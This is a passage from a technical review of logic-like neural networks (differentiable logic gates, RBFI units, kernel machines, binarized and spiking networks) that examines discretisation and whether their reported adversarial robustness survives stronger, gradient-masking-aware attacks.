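The discretisation gap is the drop in accuracy when a blended network becomes a circuit. It was negligible on MNIST, but Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found that it could reach about three percentage points on CIFAR-10 and grew with depth. They trained networks of up to 12 layers, with 256,000 gates per layer. After training, 49.81% of the units in an ordinary differentiable logic network had gate probabilities about as spread out as before. For these units, keeping the most probable gate is close to picking one at random.

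Their remedy moves the approximation from the forward pass to the backward pass. At each step they add random noise to the logarithms of a unit's 16 gate probabilities and run only the gate with the highest total. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, so each gate is selected with exactly its own probability, and the average output over the noise equals the old blend. On the backward pass they use the derivatives of a softmax over the noisy values in place of those of the hard choice, which makes this a straight-through estimator. With binary inputs, the forward pass runs a real, randomly chosen circuit at every step.

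The method reduced the gap by 98% and left no units undecided. Networks also reached the same accuracy 4.5 times faster. Adding noise alone helped, even with the blend still used on the forward pass. Adding the hard choice as well reduced the gap further but slowed training a little.

Yousefi and colleagues attribute the improvement to the noise making the loss smoother, so that small changes to the weights matter less. They prove that the noise adds a penalty on the curvature of the loss, and that this penalty is largest when the softmax temperature τ is low. But the proof neglects terms that grow even faster as τ falls, so it is least informative at low temperatures such as 0.25, where training was fastest. Their measurements of curvature support the explanation, though a simpler one may be enough. A unit that always runs a single gate in training changes less when it is reduced to one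 gate.

A small gap does not guarantee a good circuit. Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, proves that keeping the most probable gate can be a bad choice even when every unit gives almost all its probability to one gate and the blended network is perfect. Suppose 1,000 units feed a sum that should be 10, and each gives a probability of 1% to the gate that always outputs 1 and 99% to the gate that always outputs 0. The blended sum is exactly 10. Keeping the most probable gate in every unit gives a sum of 0, because the units' small errors are all in the same direction and add up. The best circuit would set ten of the units to 1.

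Gerlach switched one unit at a time in trained networks from its blend of gates to its most probable gate and measured how much the loss changed. The spread of the unit's gate probabilities predicted this change poorly. The derivative of the loss with respect to the unit's output, multiplied by the change in that output, predicted it better, with rank correlations between 0.58 and 0.99 across layers and two types of network.

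The same estimate failed when Gerlach used it to pick the best of all 16 gates. It ranked gates that changed the output a lot highest, and a slope poorly predicts the effect of a large change. Straight-through estimators have the same weakness.

Continuing to train after fixing the gates helped more than carefully choosing when to fix them. In one compact CIFAR-10 network, fixing all the gates at once after 400,000 of 600,000 steps and then continuing to train gave 66.41% accuracy. Fixing each unit when the derivative-based estimate was favourable gave 66.25%, and fixing the gates only at the end gave 64.63%. Further training presumably helps because the network's other trainable choices, such as its connections, can adapt to actual bits.

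### How far these networks scale

Both De Alfaro and Agrawal et al. left convolutional versions of their units to future work, so the evidence that pseudogradients can train these units comes from flattened MNIST images. Researchers have developed logic gate networks much further, but the accuracy of these networks tends to level off.

Brändle, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *From MNIST to ImageNet*, trained networks of two-input gates on up to 2,000 classes. On artificial data, in which a few fixed bits identify each class, these networks beat an ordinary network even at 2,000 classes. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, they came close to the ordinary network for up to 100 classes, but no version matched it beyond that. The wiring is one likely cause, since after six layers an output bit can depend on at most 64 of the 9,216 input bits, or 0.7% of the image. A single RBFI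 unit has the opposite problem, since it receives every input but responds to only one at a time.

Adding more gates to each layer does not reliably help either. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, widened a convolutional logic network on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy levelled off because many of the small gate trees had become alike. They compared pairs of trees gate by gate and counted the input combinations for which the gates gave different outputs. The average count fell from 3.05 with 128 trees in the first layer to 1.86 with 512. They then divided the trees into groups and added a small logic circuit that selects one group for each image. This raised the average to 4.89 at the same total width, and accuracy rose as well. The circuit blends the groups during training but picks only one afterwards, which adds another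 possible source of the discretisation gap.

Learning the connections as well as the gates makes much smaller networks possible. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) reports 98.45% accuracy on MNIST with a single layer of 8,000 gates. A network with fixed connections needed almost 50 times as many gates for similar accuracy. Two such layers with learned connections reached 98.92%, but accuracy usually levelled off in deeper networks. Removing the two gate types with constant outputs helped the deeper networks most, because a constant gate passes no information from one layer to the next.

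A second network can also provide a better training signal. Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, attribute the low accuracy of some logic networks to gradients that shrink at every softmax and sigmoid. They first trained an ordinary network, then trained the logic network to match the ordinary network's output probabilities as well as the correct labels. The probabilities give some feedback about every class, so the backward pass starts with more information. On 20 tabular datasets, the benefit varied widely, with improvements of up to 15%, and some logic networks became more accurate than the ordinary networks they were trained to match.

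## How robust do And- and Or-like networks look when I-FGSM follows pseudogradients?

And- and Or-like networks look less robust when I-FGSM follows pseudogradients, but still far more robust than ordinary networks trained in the same way. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, RBFI networks kept 93.27% accuracy when I-FGSM followed the true gradient and 78.92% when it followed the pseudogradient used to train them. A ReLU network kept 0.06% under I-FGSM.

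### Why a maximum should resist small changes

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on addition, because a weighted sum lets an attacker combine hundreds of tiny changes. They wondered whether less linear units, such as radial basis functions, would do better, and de Alfaro set out to answer them. To compare units, he defines a unit's sensitivity as the most its output can change, per unit of ε, when an attacker may move every input by a very small ε:

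$$s = \sup_{x}\ \limsup_{\varepsilon \to 0}\ \frac{\sup_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} |f(x) - f(x')|}{\varepsilon}$$

For a ReLU unit and an RBFI unit this gives the two rates described earlier:

$$s_{\text{ReLU}} = \sum_i |w_i|, \qquad s_{\text{RBFI}} = \sqrt{2/e}\ \max_i u_i$$

With 784 weights of average size 0.05, a ReLU unit has a sensitivity of 39, and doubling the number of inputs doubles that sensitivity. An RBFI unit whose largest scale is 3 has a sensitivity of 2.6 with any number of inputs. If it used the Euclidean distance, its sensitivity would depend on the Euclidean length of the list of scales and would be 72 for 784 scales of 3. The RBFI unit's lower sensitivity therefore comes from taking the maximum rather than from the bell-shaped curve.

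De Alfaro extends these figures to whole networks one layer at a time. A ReLU unit adds up the bounds of its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, while an RBFI unit takes only the largest product. For networks with layers of 512, 512, 512 and 10 units, he obtained these bounds:

| Network | Sensitivity bound |
|---|---|
| RBFI, scales up to 3 | 43.7 |
| RBFI, scales up to 10 | 1,073 |
| RBFI, scales up to 10, with a penalty on the bound in training | 232 |
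| ReLU | 275,296 |
| ReLU, with the strongest reported penalty on the bound | 215 |
| Sigmoid | 1,872,558 |

Even the smallest bound is too loose to prove much. At ε = 0.3 it allows an output to change by 13, although outputs only range from 0 to 1. The bound could rule out a misclassification only for ε below about 0.011, and even then only if the right class scored 1 and the others 0. The argument does show that an attacker can't add up many small effects within a unit, but one pixel can still have a large effect. If every input is at its centre and one with a scale of 3 moves by 0.3, the unit's output falls from 1 to 0.44.

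The bounds also do not predict which networks resist attacks. FGSM defeated the penalised ReLU networks even though their bounds were in the hundreds, similar to those of some RBFI networks. De Alfaro acknowledges that the formulas do not describe a network's sensitivity accurately, and uses them mainly as a penalty in training.

The bound grows with depth because each layer can multiply it by 2.6. Other units built on a maximum avoid this. *On sparse connectivity, adversarial robustness, and a novel model of the artificial neuron* (2020) proposes a "strong neuron" that uses the minimum for And and the maximum for Or, and points out that with binary weights, a change of at most ε in the inputs changes the outputs by at most ε. The ℓ∞-distance unit in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) has the same property, since moving every input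 by ε changes the largest distance by no more than ε. The sensitivity of a network built from such units would therefore stay at 1 even with a hundred layers.

### Attacks that follow the true gradient

Because the bounds proved so little, the case for RBFI networks in 2018 rested on attacks. De Alfaro trained five RBFI networks, ten ReLU networks and ten sigmoid networks on ordinary MNIST images. He ran FGSM and ten-step I-FGSM on all 10,000 test images. PGD needs much more computation, so he ran it on one network of each type and the first 5,000 images, with 20 random starts of 100 steps each. He also blended each image with random noise, which changes no pixel by more than ε. At ε = 0.3 the accuracies were:

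| Attack | RBFI | ReLU | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.96% | 98.62% | 96.88% |
| Random noise | 96.23% | 79.36% | 56.57% |
| FGSM | 94.90% | 1.98% | 0.71% |
| I-FGSM | 93.27% | 0.06% | 0.11% |
| PGD | 93.32% | 67.40% | 38.78% |

De Alfaro was cautious about FGSM and I-FGSM, although these figures, taken at face value, make RBFI networks look almost immune. He compared the failure of these attacks to the failure seen with defensive distillation, and suggested that the gradient near a valid image contains little information about where adversarial examples lie. He trusted PGD more because it explores the permitted region from random points.

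The true gradient contains little information because each RBFI unit passes it back to only one of its inputs. The gradient from an output unit therefore reaches only one unit in each of the three earlier layers, and then one pixel. With ten output units, and barring ties, at most ten of the 784 pixels have a nonzero gradient.

FGSM moves only the pixels with a nonzero gradient, so it changed at most ten pixels per image. I-FGSM can change a different ten pixels at each step, but its ten steps of 0.03 add up to at most 3 units of change across the image, while ε = 0.3 allows 235. Against the ReLU network, the same attack could move hundreds of pixels by the full 0.3, even though clamping cancels any step that would take a pixel below 0 or above 1.

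### The same attacks with pseudogradients

Four months later, Agrawal and colleagues repeated the attacks with both kinds of derivative. For the pseudogradient attacks, they used the two pseudoderivatives from training, which pass feedback to every input of a maximum and keep it from fading far from a unit's centre. They expected these attacks to be stronger for the same reasons that pseudogradients train the networks better. The results at ε = 0.3, with standard deviations across five networks where available, were:

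| Attack | True gradient | Pseudogradient |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 94.90% ± 0.35 | 85.88% ± 2.02 |
| I-FGSM | 93.27% ± 0.48 | 78.92% ± 1.91 |
| PGD | 92.30% | 90.70% |

The drop from the networks' clean accuracy of 96.96% measures the attacks better than the final accuracy does, because the networks already misclassified about 3% of the unaltered images. I-FGSM reduced accuracy by 3.7 points with the true gradient and by 18.0 with the pseudogradient. For FGSM, the drops were 2.1 and 11.1 points. The networks and the permitted changes were the same in each pair of attacks, so I-FGSM with the true gradient did only about a fifth of the damage it could do.

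The standard deviations are also much larger with the pseudogradient. The five networks looked almost equally robust under the weak attacks, but the stronger attacks revealed differences between them.

PGD hardly improved. Agrawal and colleagues ran it on only one network and 1,000 images, with 100 random starts of 100 steps per image, so the 1.6-point difference amounts to 16 images.

### One unit under both attacks

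A small invented unit shows where the extra damage comes from. Its three inputs have current values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and each has centre 0 and scale 3. The weighted squared distances are therefore 3.24, 2.25 and 0.09, and the largest gives an output of $e^{-3.24} \approx 0.039$. The attacker wants to raise this output, with ε = 0.3 and ten signed steps of 0.03.

The true derivatives of the output with respect to the three inputs are −0.42, 0 and 0, so the first step lowers only the first input. The pseudogradient is −5.2, −1.6 and −0.04, so the first step lowers all three. The third entry is tiny, but a signed step uses only its sign. The two attacks then go as follows:

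| Steps taken | Inputs, true gradient | Output | Inputs, pseudogradient | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.039 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 0.51, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.096 | 0.51, 0.41, 0.01 | 0.096 |
| 7 | 0.45, 0.44, 0.10 | 0.162 | 0.39, 0.29, 0.00 | 0.254 |
| 10 | 0.39, 0.41, 0.10 | 0.220 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.00 | 0.445 |

Both attacks give the same outputs for the first three steps, because the first input is still the furthest from its centre. After the fourth step, the second input is the furthest, and from then on the true-gradient attack alternates between the two. The pseudogradient attack lowers both inputs at every step and reaches 0.445, the highest output possible within ε, since the first input can't go below 0.3.

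The problem gets worse with more inputs. If eleven inputs share the largest distance, ten true-gradient steps can move only ten of them, so the output does not change. A unit with 784 inputs can easily have that many at nearly the same distance.

This masking works in only one direction. An attacker can lower the unit's output by moving just one input away from its centre, and the true gradient identifies the best one to move. Raising the output requires moving every distant input closer, but the true gradient identifies only one at a time. The true gradient therefore works well for switching And units off but poorly for switching them on. The reverse is true for Or units, which output one minus an And unit's output.

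### Why the PGD results say little

The PGD figures of 92.30% and 90.70% for RBFI networks are weak evidence of robustness. PGD normally searches more thoroughly than I-FGSM, but the version in these experiments missed most of the adversarial examples for a plain ReLU network.

The ReLU result is also strange because the network's accuracy under PGD rose from 67.40% with 20 restarts in 2018 to 81.20% with 100 restarts in 2019, although extra restarts can't raise accuracy. The figures for clean images, FGSM and I-FGSM match exactly between the two papers, which suggests that the networks were the same. The 2019 test used only the first 2,000 images instead of the first 5,000, but that could explain the difference only if accuracy on the next 3,000 images were at most 58%, which seems unlikely. The tests may have used different training runs, or the attack may have changed in some unreported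 way.

AdaDelta, the optimiser that set PGD's step sizes, should partly correct the bias towards large gradient entries that de Alfaro blamed for the attack's weakness, because it divides each pixel's gradient entry $g$ by that entry's recent typical size:

$$\Delta x = \frac{\sqrt{\overline{\Delta x^2} + c}}{\sqrt{\overline{g^2} + c}}\; g$$

The bars denote running averages, and $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. PyTorch sets it to $10^{-6}$ by default. If the experiments used the defaults, a pixel with a large, steady gradient entry would move about 0.4 in 100 steps. The permitted interval is 0.6 wide, so some random starts would be too far from the best value to reach it.

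Pixels with small entries would move much less. When $g$ is far below 0.001, $c$ dominates both square roots and the step is about the size of $g$. An entry of 0.00005, plausible for a confident ReLU network, would move its pixel by only 0.005 in 100 steps. The search would then amount to little more than trying 100 random images. I-FGSM can move the same pixel by the full 0.3.

### The loss, the data and the missing tests

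Even the pseudogradient version of I-FGSM was not especially strong. It took only ten steps from one starting point, using pseudoderivatives that de Alfaro had chosen for training. It also tried to increase the square-error loss used in training, which is a poor guide to misclassification. For outputs $y_k$ and targets $t_k$, this loss is $\sum_k (y_k - t_k)^2$, and its derivative with respect to each output is $2(y_k - t_k)$. If the true class scores 0.95 and the next-highest class scores 0.40, the derivatives are −0.1 and 0.8, so the attack gives eight times as much weight to raising the second score as to lowering the first.

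Suppose that brightening a pixel lowers the true class's score at a rate of 1 and the rival's at a rate of 0.2. The true class's lead shrinks at a rate of 0.8, so the attacker should brighten the pixel. But the loss changes at a rate of 0.1 − 0.16 = −0.06, so the attack darkens it. A loss based on the difference between the two scores would give the right direction.

Agrawal and colleagues took their upper bound from whichever attack left the lower average accuracy at each ε. A stricter test counts an image as robust only if it survives every attack. The networks misclassified 21.08% of images under I-FGSM with pseudogradients and 9.30% under PGD with pseudogradients, both including the 3% they misclassified without an attack. If the 1,000 images in the PGD test were typical, about 73% to 79% of images would survive both attacks, depending on how much the errors overlap. Counting the true-gradient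 attacks too could lower that range.

The choice of dataset also favours RBFI networks. MNIST pixels are nearly all close to 0 or 1, and de Alfaro used this to choose the maximum scale of 3, which lets a unit distinguish 0 from 0.3. If a first-layer unit has a centre of 0 and a scale of 3 for a white (1) pixel, its output is at most 0.0001. An attacker who darkens the pixel by 0.3 raises this limit to only 0.012, so the unit stays off. If the pixel is a medium grey of 0.5, the same change raises the limit from 0.11 to 0.70.

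Black and white pixels are therefore resistant to changes of 0.3. Rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 would undo any such change to a pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8. Some of the robustness comes from the images and might largely disappear on photographs, which have many intermediate values.

Neither paper tested this, because both used only MNIST and fully connected networks. Searches of arXiv and the web turn up no later attack on RBFI or MWD networks, so the lowest published figures still come from the networks' designers. The lack of later attacks is weak evidence that the networks are robust, since few people seem to have tried to attack them.

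### How much of the robustness was real?

The first evaluation reported that accuracy stayed well above 90%, but changing only the derivatives reduced it to 79%, which means that much of what the evaluation measured was masking. In the same evaluation, de Alfaro used true-gradient PGD to show that networks with scales of up to 10 were less robust, and that a small penalty on the sensitivity bound recovered most of the lost robustness. He chose PGD because he considered RBFI networks "generally impervious" to FGSM and I-FGSM, which was true only of the true-gradient versions of those attacks. The penalty may have made the networks more robust, or it may only have made them harder for a weak attack to search.

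But masking can't account for all of the difference from ordinary networks. Under the pseudogradient attack, the And- and Or-like networks still had 78.92% accuracy, compared with 0.06% for ReLU and 0.11% for sigmoid networks. A stronger attack might reduce that figure a great deal at ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.2, however, Agrawal and colleagues have certified that accuracy stays above 80% under any attack.

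The comparison with adversarial training is less convincing. Agrawal and colleagues trained ReLU networks at ε = 0.3 on a mixture of clean images and images altered by FGSM, I-FGSM or PGD. For ε of 0.05 and above, RBFI networks kept higher accuracy than any of these under the best attacks tried. But each result came from a single run of ten passes through the data, and the PGD used in training was the weak version. De Alfaro found that networks trained on it did badly under FGSM and I-FGSM, whereas training against a strong attack should also protect against simpler ones. Mosbach and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network kept 88.0% accuracy at ε = 0.3 after 10,000 random starts, well above 78.92%. The architectures differ, but the gap is enough reason to doubt that RBFI units beat good adversarial training.

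### Other And- and Or-like designs

Two researchers made networks more logic-like in other ways. Fontana (2021), in *And/or trade-off in artificial neurons*, calls a unit And-like if few combinations of inputs activate it. His units still add up their inputs, but he rescales the positive weights to sum to 1 and limits the total size of the negative weights to 1. An attacker who moves every input by ε can therefore change the sum by at most 2ε, however many inputs there are. After accounting for the slopes of his sigmoids, each unit's sensitivity is at most 4, so limiting the weights has much the same effect as taking a maximum.

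On MNIST, Fontana's fully connected network classified 96.4% of clean images correctly. At ε = 0.3, its accuracy was 71.4% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD, while a plain network's was 0.0% under FGSM. The PGD figure may still be too high, because training rewarded units for outputs near 0 or 1, where a sigmoid is almost flat and gives an attacker little gradient. Fontana notes that an earlier defence based on saturation failed once attackers restored the gradients. He argues that his limits on the weights make saturation harder to reach, but he did not test his network with a pseudogradient or a gradient-free attack.

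Le (2019), in *Robust Deep Neural Networks Inspired by Fuzzy Logic*, tested convolutional networks on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Le added logic-like features to a ReLU network one at a time, including a maximum over four weighted sums as an Or and a minimum over two weighted sums as an And. Adding the minimum helped most. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, it raised accuracy under five steps of I-FGSM from 3% to 16%.

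The sensitivity argument may explain why the 16% is so far below the 79% for RBFI networks. Le's minimum compares weighted sums, and hundreds of small changes can still add up within each sum. The maximum in an RBFI unit compares individual inputs, so an attacker has no sum to exploit.

Le saw no sign of masking, because I-FGSM did more damage than FGSM, which left 66%, or the gradient-free attack SPSA, which left 52%. On CIFAR-10, none of the networks kept more than 3% under I-FGSM. But the limit was again 0.3, far above 0.031, so this result does not show how logic-like networks would perform on photographs at the usual limit.

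### Kernel machines, another distance-based family

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, studied models that also classify an input by its distance from fixed points. A kernel machine stores the training examples $x_i$ and computes its class scores as

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i K(x, x_i)$$

where the kernel $K$ measures how similar $x$ is to each stored example and the weights $\alpha_i$ come from training. The Gaussian kernel is $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$ and the Laplacian kernel is $e^{-d/\sigma}$, where $d$ is the Euclidean distance and σ sets how quickly similarity falls. Because this distance adds up contributions from every pixel, the argument for RBFI units does not carry over in full.

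The group attacked these models with PGD and part of AutoAttack, then checked for masking with SPSA. This attack picks a random direction Δ whose entries are all +1 or −1, measures the loss a small distance α forwards and backwards, and estimates the gradient as

$$\hat g = \frac{J(x + \alpha\Delta) - J(x - \alpha\Delta)}{2\alpha}\,\Delta$$

averaged over several directions. It exposed severe masking in one family of models, the Laplacian random feature classifiers. These approximate a kernel machine using thousands of random waves, which avoids comparing the input with every stored example. One such model on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in MNIST's format, had the following accuracies:

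| ε | PGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.43% | 89.43% |
| 1/255 | 87.22% | 77.11% |
| 8/255 | 84.62% | 30.12% |
| 20/255 | 81.08% | 8.55% |
| 55/255 | 59.37% | 8.04% |

Yadav and colleagues attribute the masking to the waves' frequencies. For the Laplacian kernel, these come from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extremely large values fairly often. A wave with a very high frequency can have a steep slope even if its amplitude is too small to matter. For example, the function $x + 0.0001\sin(10^6 x)$ rises steadily apart from tiny ripples, but its derivative swings between −99 and 101, so the derivative's sign is almost random. If SPSA compares points 0.001 on either side, the ripples can change the estimated slope of 1 by no more than 0.1, so the estimate has the right sign. The function's gradient is accurate, and neither zero nor sparse, but it describes the function only over distances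 too short to help an attacker.

Laplacian models that compare the input directly with the stored examples showed no such reversal. One trained with the square loss on KMNIST kept 69.53% accuracy under PGD at 20/255 and 83.35% under SPSA. The Gaussian models showed no reversal either. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models do not mask their gradients.

That conclusion is too strong, because their SPSA attack was weak. It averaged only 16 random directions per step, or 32 for models trained with the logistic loss. If all 784 gradient entries were the same size, averaging 16 directions would get about 56% of the signs right, and averaging 32 would get 58%. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, SPSA left one Gaussian model with 50.23% accuracy at 20/255, while PGD left it with 8.29%. An attack this weak can detect severe masking but could easily miss a moderate amount.

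This matters most for the study's most impressive result, on KMNIST at 40/255, where a Gaussian model trained with the logistic loss kept 73.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained convolutional network. Yadav and colleagues report SPSA results for that model on FashionMNIST and on QMNIST, an extended version of MNIST, but not on KMNIST. They acknowledge that attacks designed for neural networks may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines, but consider this unlikely because the loss should be smooth.

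## Are binarized and spiking networks robust, or only hard to differentiate?

Without adversarial training, binarized and spiking networks are mainly hard to differentiate. Binarized networks that seemed to keep up to 78% accuracy under PGD fall to almost 0% when the attacker rescales their scores. The measured robustness of a spiking network can depend more on the attacker's choice of surrogate gradient than on the network. Adversarially trained versions of both keep some accuracy under the best attacks so far, but less than the first evaluations suggested.

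A binarized network limits its weights, or both its weights and its activations, to −1 and +1, so each weight takes one bit of memory instead of 32. The neurons of a spiking network add up their input over several time steps and send a pulse, or spike, whenever the total crosses a threshold. Designers want both kinds of network for phones and other low-power devices.

Training a binarized or spiking network requires a pseudoderivative for a hard threshold, but attackers don't always need one. If only the weights are binary, the scores are still a differentiable function of the image, and backpropagation gives the true gradient. If the activations are binary or the neurons spike, the true gradient is zero for nearly every image, so the attacker has to choose a pseudoderivative.

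### The first claim for binarized networks

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, proposed robustness as a further benefit of binarization. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST with the straight-through estimator and attacked them with FGSM at ε = 0.3. They also ran a black-box attack, in which FGSM followed the gradient of a substitute network. For their largest networks without adversarial training, the accuracies were:

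| Network | White-box FGSM | Black-box FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 17% | 73% |
| Binary | 78% | 39% |
| Binary, with a learned scaling factor | 16% | 54% |

The binary network looks by far the most robust in the first column and the least robust in the second. The third row suggests why. Adding a scaling factor, a small number such as 0.01 that multiplies the hidden-layer activations, removed the whole advantage under white-box FGSM.

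Galloway and colleagues themselves suspected gradient masking. Sums of many ±1 values are large, and the logits in one of their binary networks were about four times as large as those in the full-precision network. They compared this to defensive distillation.

They also suspected that jumps in the network's output caused a second kind of masking. To illustrate this, they trained a tiny network on the two-input AND function. With one binarized layer, the network still learned a reasonable boundary between the classes, but its derivative had sharp edges and peaks. When they doubled the number of hidden units, the derivative carried almost no useful information.

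Galloway and colleagues put more trust in networks that pick some of their binary weights at random on every run. One kept 38% accuracy after 1,000 steps of a strong attack by Carlini and Wagner, while ordinary binary networks kept 19% and full-precision networks 0%. They explained that the network changes at every step of the attack, but they did not test the usual countermeasure of averaging the gradient over many random draws. The black-box results show no benefit from randomness. After adversarial training with PGD, the largest random network kept 77.9% accuracy under the black-box attack, while a comparable network with fixed binary weights kept 96.4%.

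### Rescaling the logits

Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, repeated the test with larger networks on CIFAR-10, using 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. The last column of the table shows the accuracy after their correction:

| Network | No attack | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 20 starts | Rescaled PGD, 1 start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 94.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
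| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.18% | 26.98% | 17.91% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 87.67% | 8.57% | 1.94% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16, full precision | 93.31% | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.53% | 47.32% | 38.49% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 89.69% | 78.01% | 59.26% | 0.01% |

Before correcting the attack, they looked for signs of gradient masking in ResNet-18. Giving PGD more steps did not make it more effective. Adversarial examples made on the full-precision network fooled the binary networks more often than PGD examples made with the binary networks' own gradients. Accuracy did fall when they raised ε, as expected without masking, but they attributed this to the random start, which moves further from the image as ε grows. On the VGG-16 network that kept 78.01% accuracy under PGD, the gradient-free Square Attack reduced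 accuracy to 16.67%.

The correction multiplies all the logits by a positive number β before the softmax. Like Carlini and Wagner's division by the temperature, this leaves the network's answers, and so its adversarial examples, unchanged. If $D$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels and $t$ is the label, the gradient of the loss becomes

$$\nabla_x J_\beta = \beta\, D^\top \left(p(\beta) - t\right), \qquad p(\beta) = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta z)$$

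With β = 0.1, for example, a lead of 50 shrinks to 5, which is small enough that neither class's error signal rounds to zero. But β cannot be arbitrarily small, because it also multiplies the whole gradient.

Gupta and Ajanthan choose β in two steps. They first set it to one over the average singular value of $D$, which measures how strongly the logits respond to the image. For ResNet-18 with binary weights that average was 35, compared with 8 at full precision. They then make sure that the true class's probability stays at least ρ below 1. If $d$ is the number of classes and γ is the gap between the largest and smallest logits, no rival trails by more than γ, so

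$$p_y \le \frac{1}{1 + (d-1)\,e^{-\beta\gamma}}$$

The right-hand side is below $1 - \rho$ if

$$\beta < \frac{1}{\gamma} \log \frac{(d-1)(1-\rho)}{\rho}$$

With ten classes and ρ set to 0.01, β must be less than 6.8/γ. A second method chooses the β that maximizes the curvature of the loss around each image, and gives nearly the same results.

Their measurements on a ResNet-18 with binary weights show the problem. An image has 3,072 components, so the vector of its gradient's signs has an L2 norm of 55.4 if no entry is zero. The average norm over 500 images was 43.9 before rescaling and 55.5 afterwards. If each image's gradient was either entirely zero or entirely nonzero, about a fifth of the images had no gradient at all before rescaling. This network has no binary activations, so the attack did not use a false derivative. The masking came from the loss, as it did in defensive distillation.

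An attacker does need a pseudogradient for the networks with binary activations. Rescaling the logits was enough to bring their accuracy down to 0.01% or 0.03%, so the straight-through estimator, chosen for training, was evidently good enough for an attack as well.

Multiplying the logits by β also changes how much weight the attack gives each wrong class. If the true class's logit is 2 above one wrong class's and 4 above another's, the attack weights the closer class 7.4 times as heavily with β = 1, but only 1.2 times as heavily with β = 0.1. This probably explains why a fixed β of 0.1 weakened the attack on an adversarially trained full-precision network, whose logits were not already saturated. The network's accuracy was 48.73% under PGD and 61.27% under PGD with β = 0.1.

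The same network kept 47.17% accuracy when β was chosen by the first method. Three adversarially trained networks with binary weights kept between 39.35% and 42.14%, within two percentage points of their accuracy under ordinary PGD. Adversarial training therefore gave the binary networks some robustness that rescaling does not remove, but less than it gave the full-precision network.

Binarized networks do not always mask gradients either. Designers of binarized networks for ImageNet usually keep the first and last layers at full precision and add scaling factors to the others. Gupta and Ajanthan found that ordinary FGSM and PGD succeed completely against such networks, which fits the effect of the scaling factor on MNIST.

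### Attacking a binarized network by integer programming

Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018), in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, avoided derivatives altogether. When all activations are binary, finding the best attack is a problem of choosing the right pattern of on and off units, and solvers for integer programs handle problems of that kind. The objective is the score of a chosen wrong class minus the score of the current class. For every hidden unit, the program has a variable $a$ for the weighted sum of its inputs and a variable $h$ that must be 0 or 1. If $a$ can only lie between a negative number $L$ and a positive number $U$, two constraints reproduce the threshold:

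$$a \le U h, \qquad a \ge L(1 - h)$$

The constraints force $a$ to be at least 0 when $h = 1$ and at most 0 when $h = 0$. If the solver finishes, it has found the best attack within ε. On a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, at ε = 0.01, the solver took 27 seconds per image on average. With 200 units per layer it took 777 seconds, and with larger networks or a larger ε it mostly ran out of time.

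Their faster method, IProp, works backwards through the network. Each unit in the last hidden layer has an ideal value, which depends on whether it contributes more to the wrong class or to the current one. IProp picks a few units that don't have their ideal value and solves a small integer program to find a pattern in the previous layer that would switch them. It repeats this down to the first layer, where it looks for a pixel change within ε. It then runs the real network on the changed image and keeps the change if the score difference improves.

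On 100 test images each from MNIST and FashionMNIST, IProp changed the network's prediction more often than iterated FGSM for nearly every architecture and ε. Khalil and colleagues attributed this to FGSM's replacement of the threshold with a straight line clipped at −1 and 1. They plotted the outputs of a small network and its smooth version as one input varied, and the two behaved quite differently.

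Pseudogradients may still be useful here. Gupta and Ajanthan later followed the same protocol on an MNIST network with five hidden layers, and their rescaled PGD beat IProp at every ε they tried. Saturation alone cannot explain the reversal, because the FGSM in the earlier comparison already maximised a difference of logits. One possible cause is that Khalil and colleagues seem to have taken derivatives from the smooth network as a whole, whereas BPDA works best with the real network on the forward pass. The integer program still has the advantage of finding the true optimum on small networks, where gradient attacks often fell well short of it.

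### How a spiking neuron hides its gradient

The most common spiking neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. At each time step its potential $V$ decays by a factor λ and takes in new input $I$:

$$V_{t+1} = \lambda V_t + (1 - \lambda)\, I_{t+1}$$

When $V$ reaches the threshold, the neuron sends a spike and $V$ returns to zero. With λ = 0.5, a threshold of 1 and a constant input of 1.2, the potential is 0.6, then 0.9, then 1.05, so the neuron spikes at the third step. Over four steps, any input between about 1.07 and 1.33 produces exactly one spike. The number of spikes is a staircase function of the input, like the one-input classifier's, although the timing of a spike can change even when the number doesn't.

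The surrogates for the threshold's derivative are bumps centred on the threshold. Training works with many different bumps, and researchers had usually attacked a network with the one used to train it. Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking the Spike*, asked whether the choice matters more to an attacker. They ran Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on 1,000 correctly classified images at ε = 0.031. The forward pass never changed, and they tried seven surrogates on the backward pass. For a spiking VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, the results were:

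| Surrogate | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Arctangent | 5.4% |
| Error function (a Gaussian bump) | 9.4% |
| Piecewise linear (a triangle) | 10.1% |
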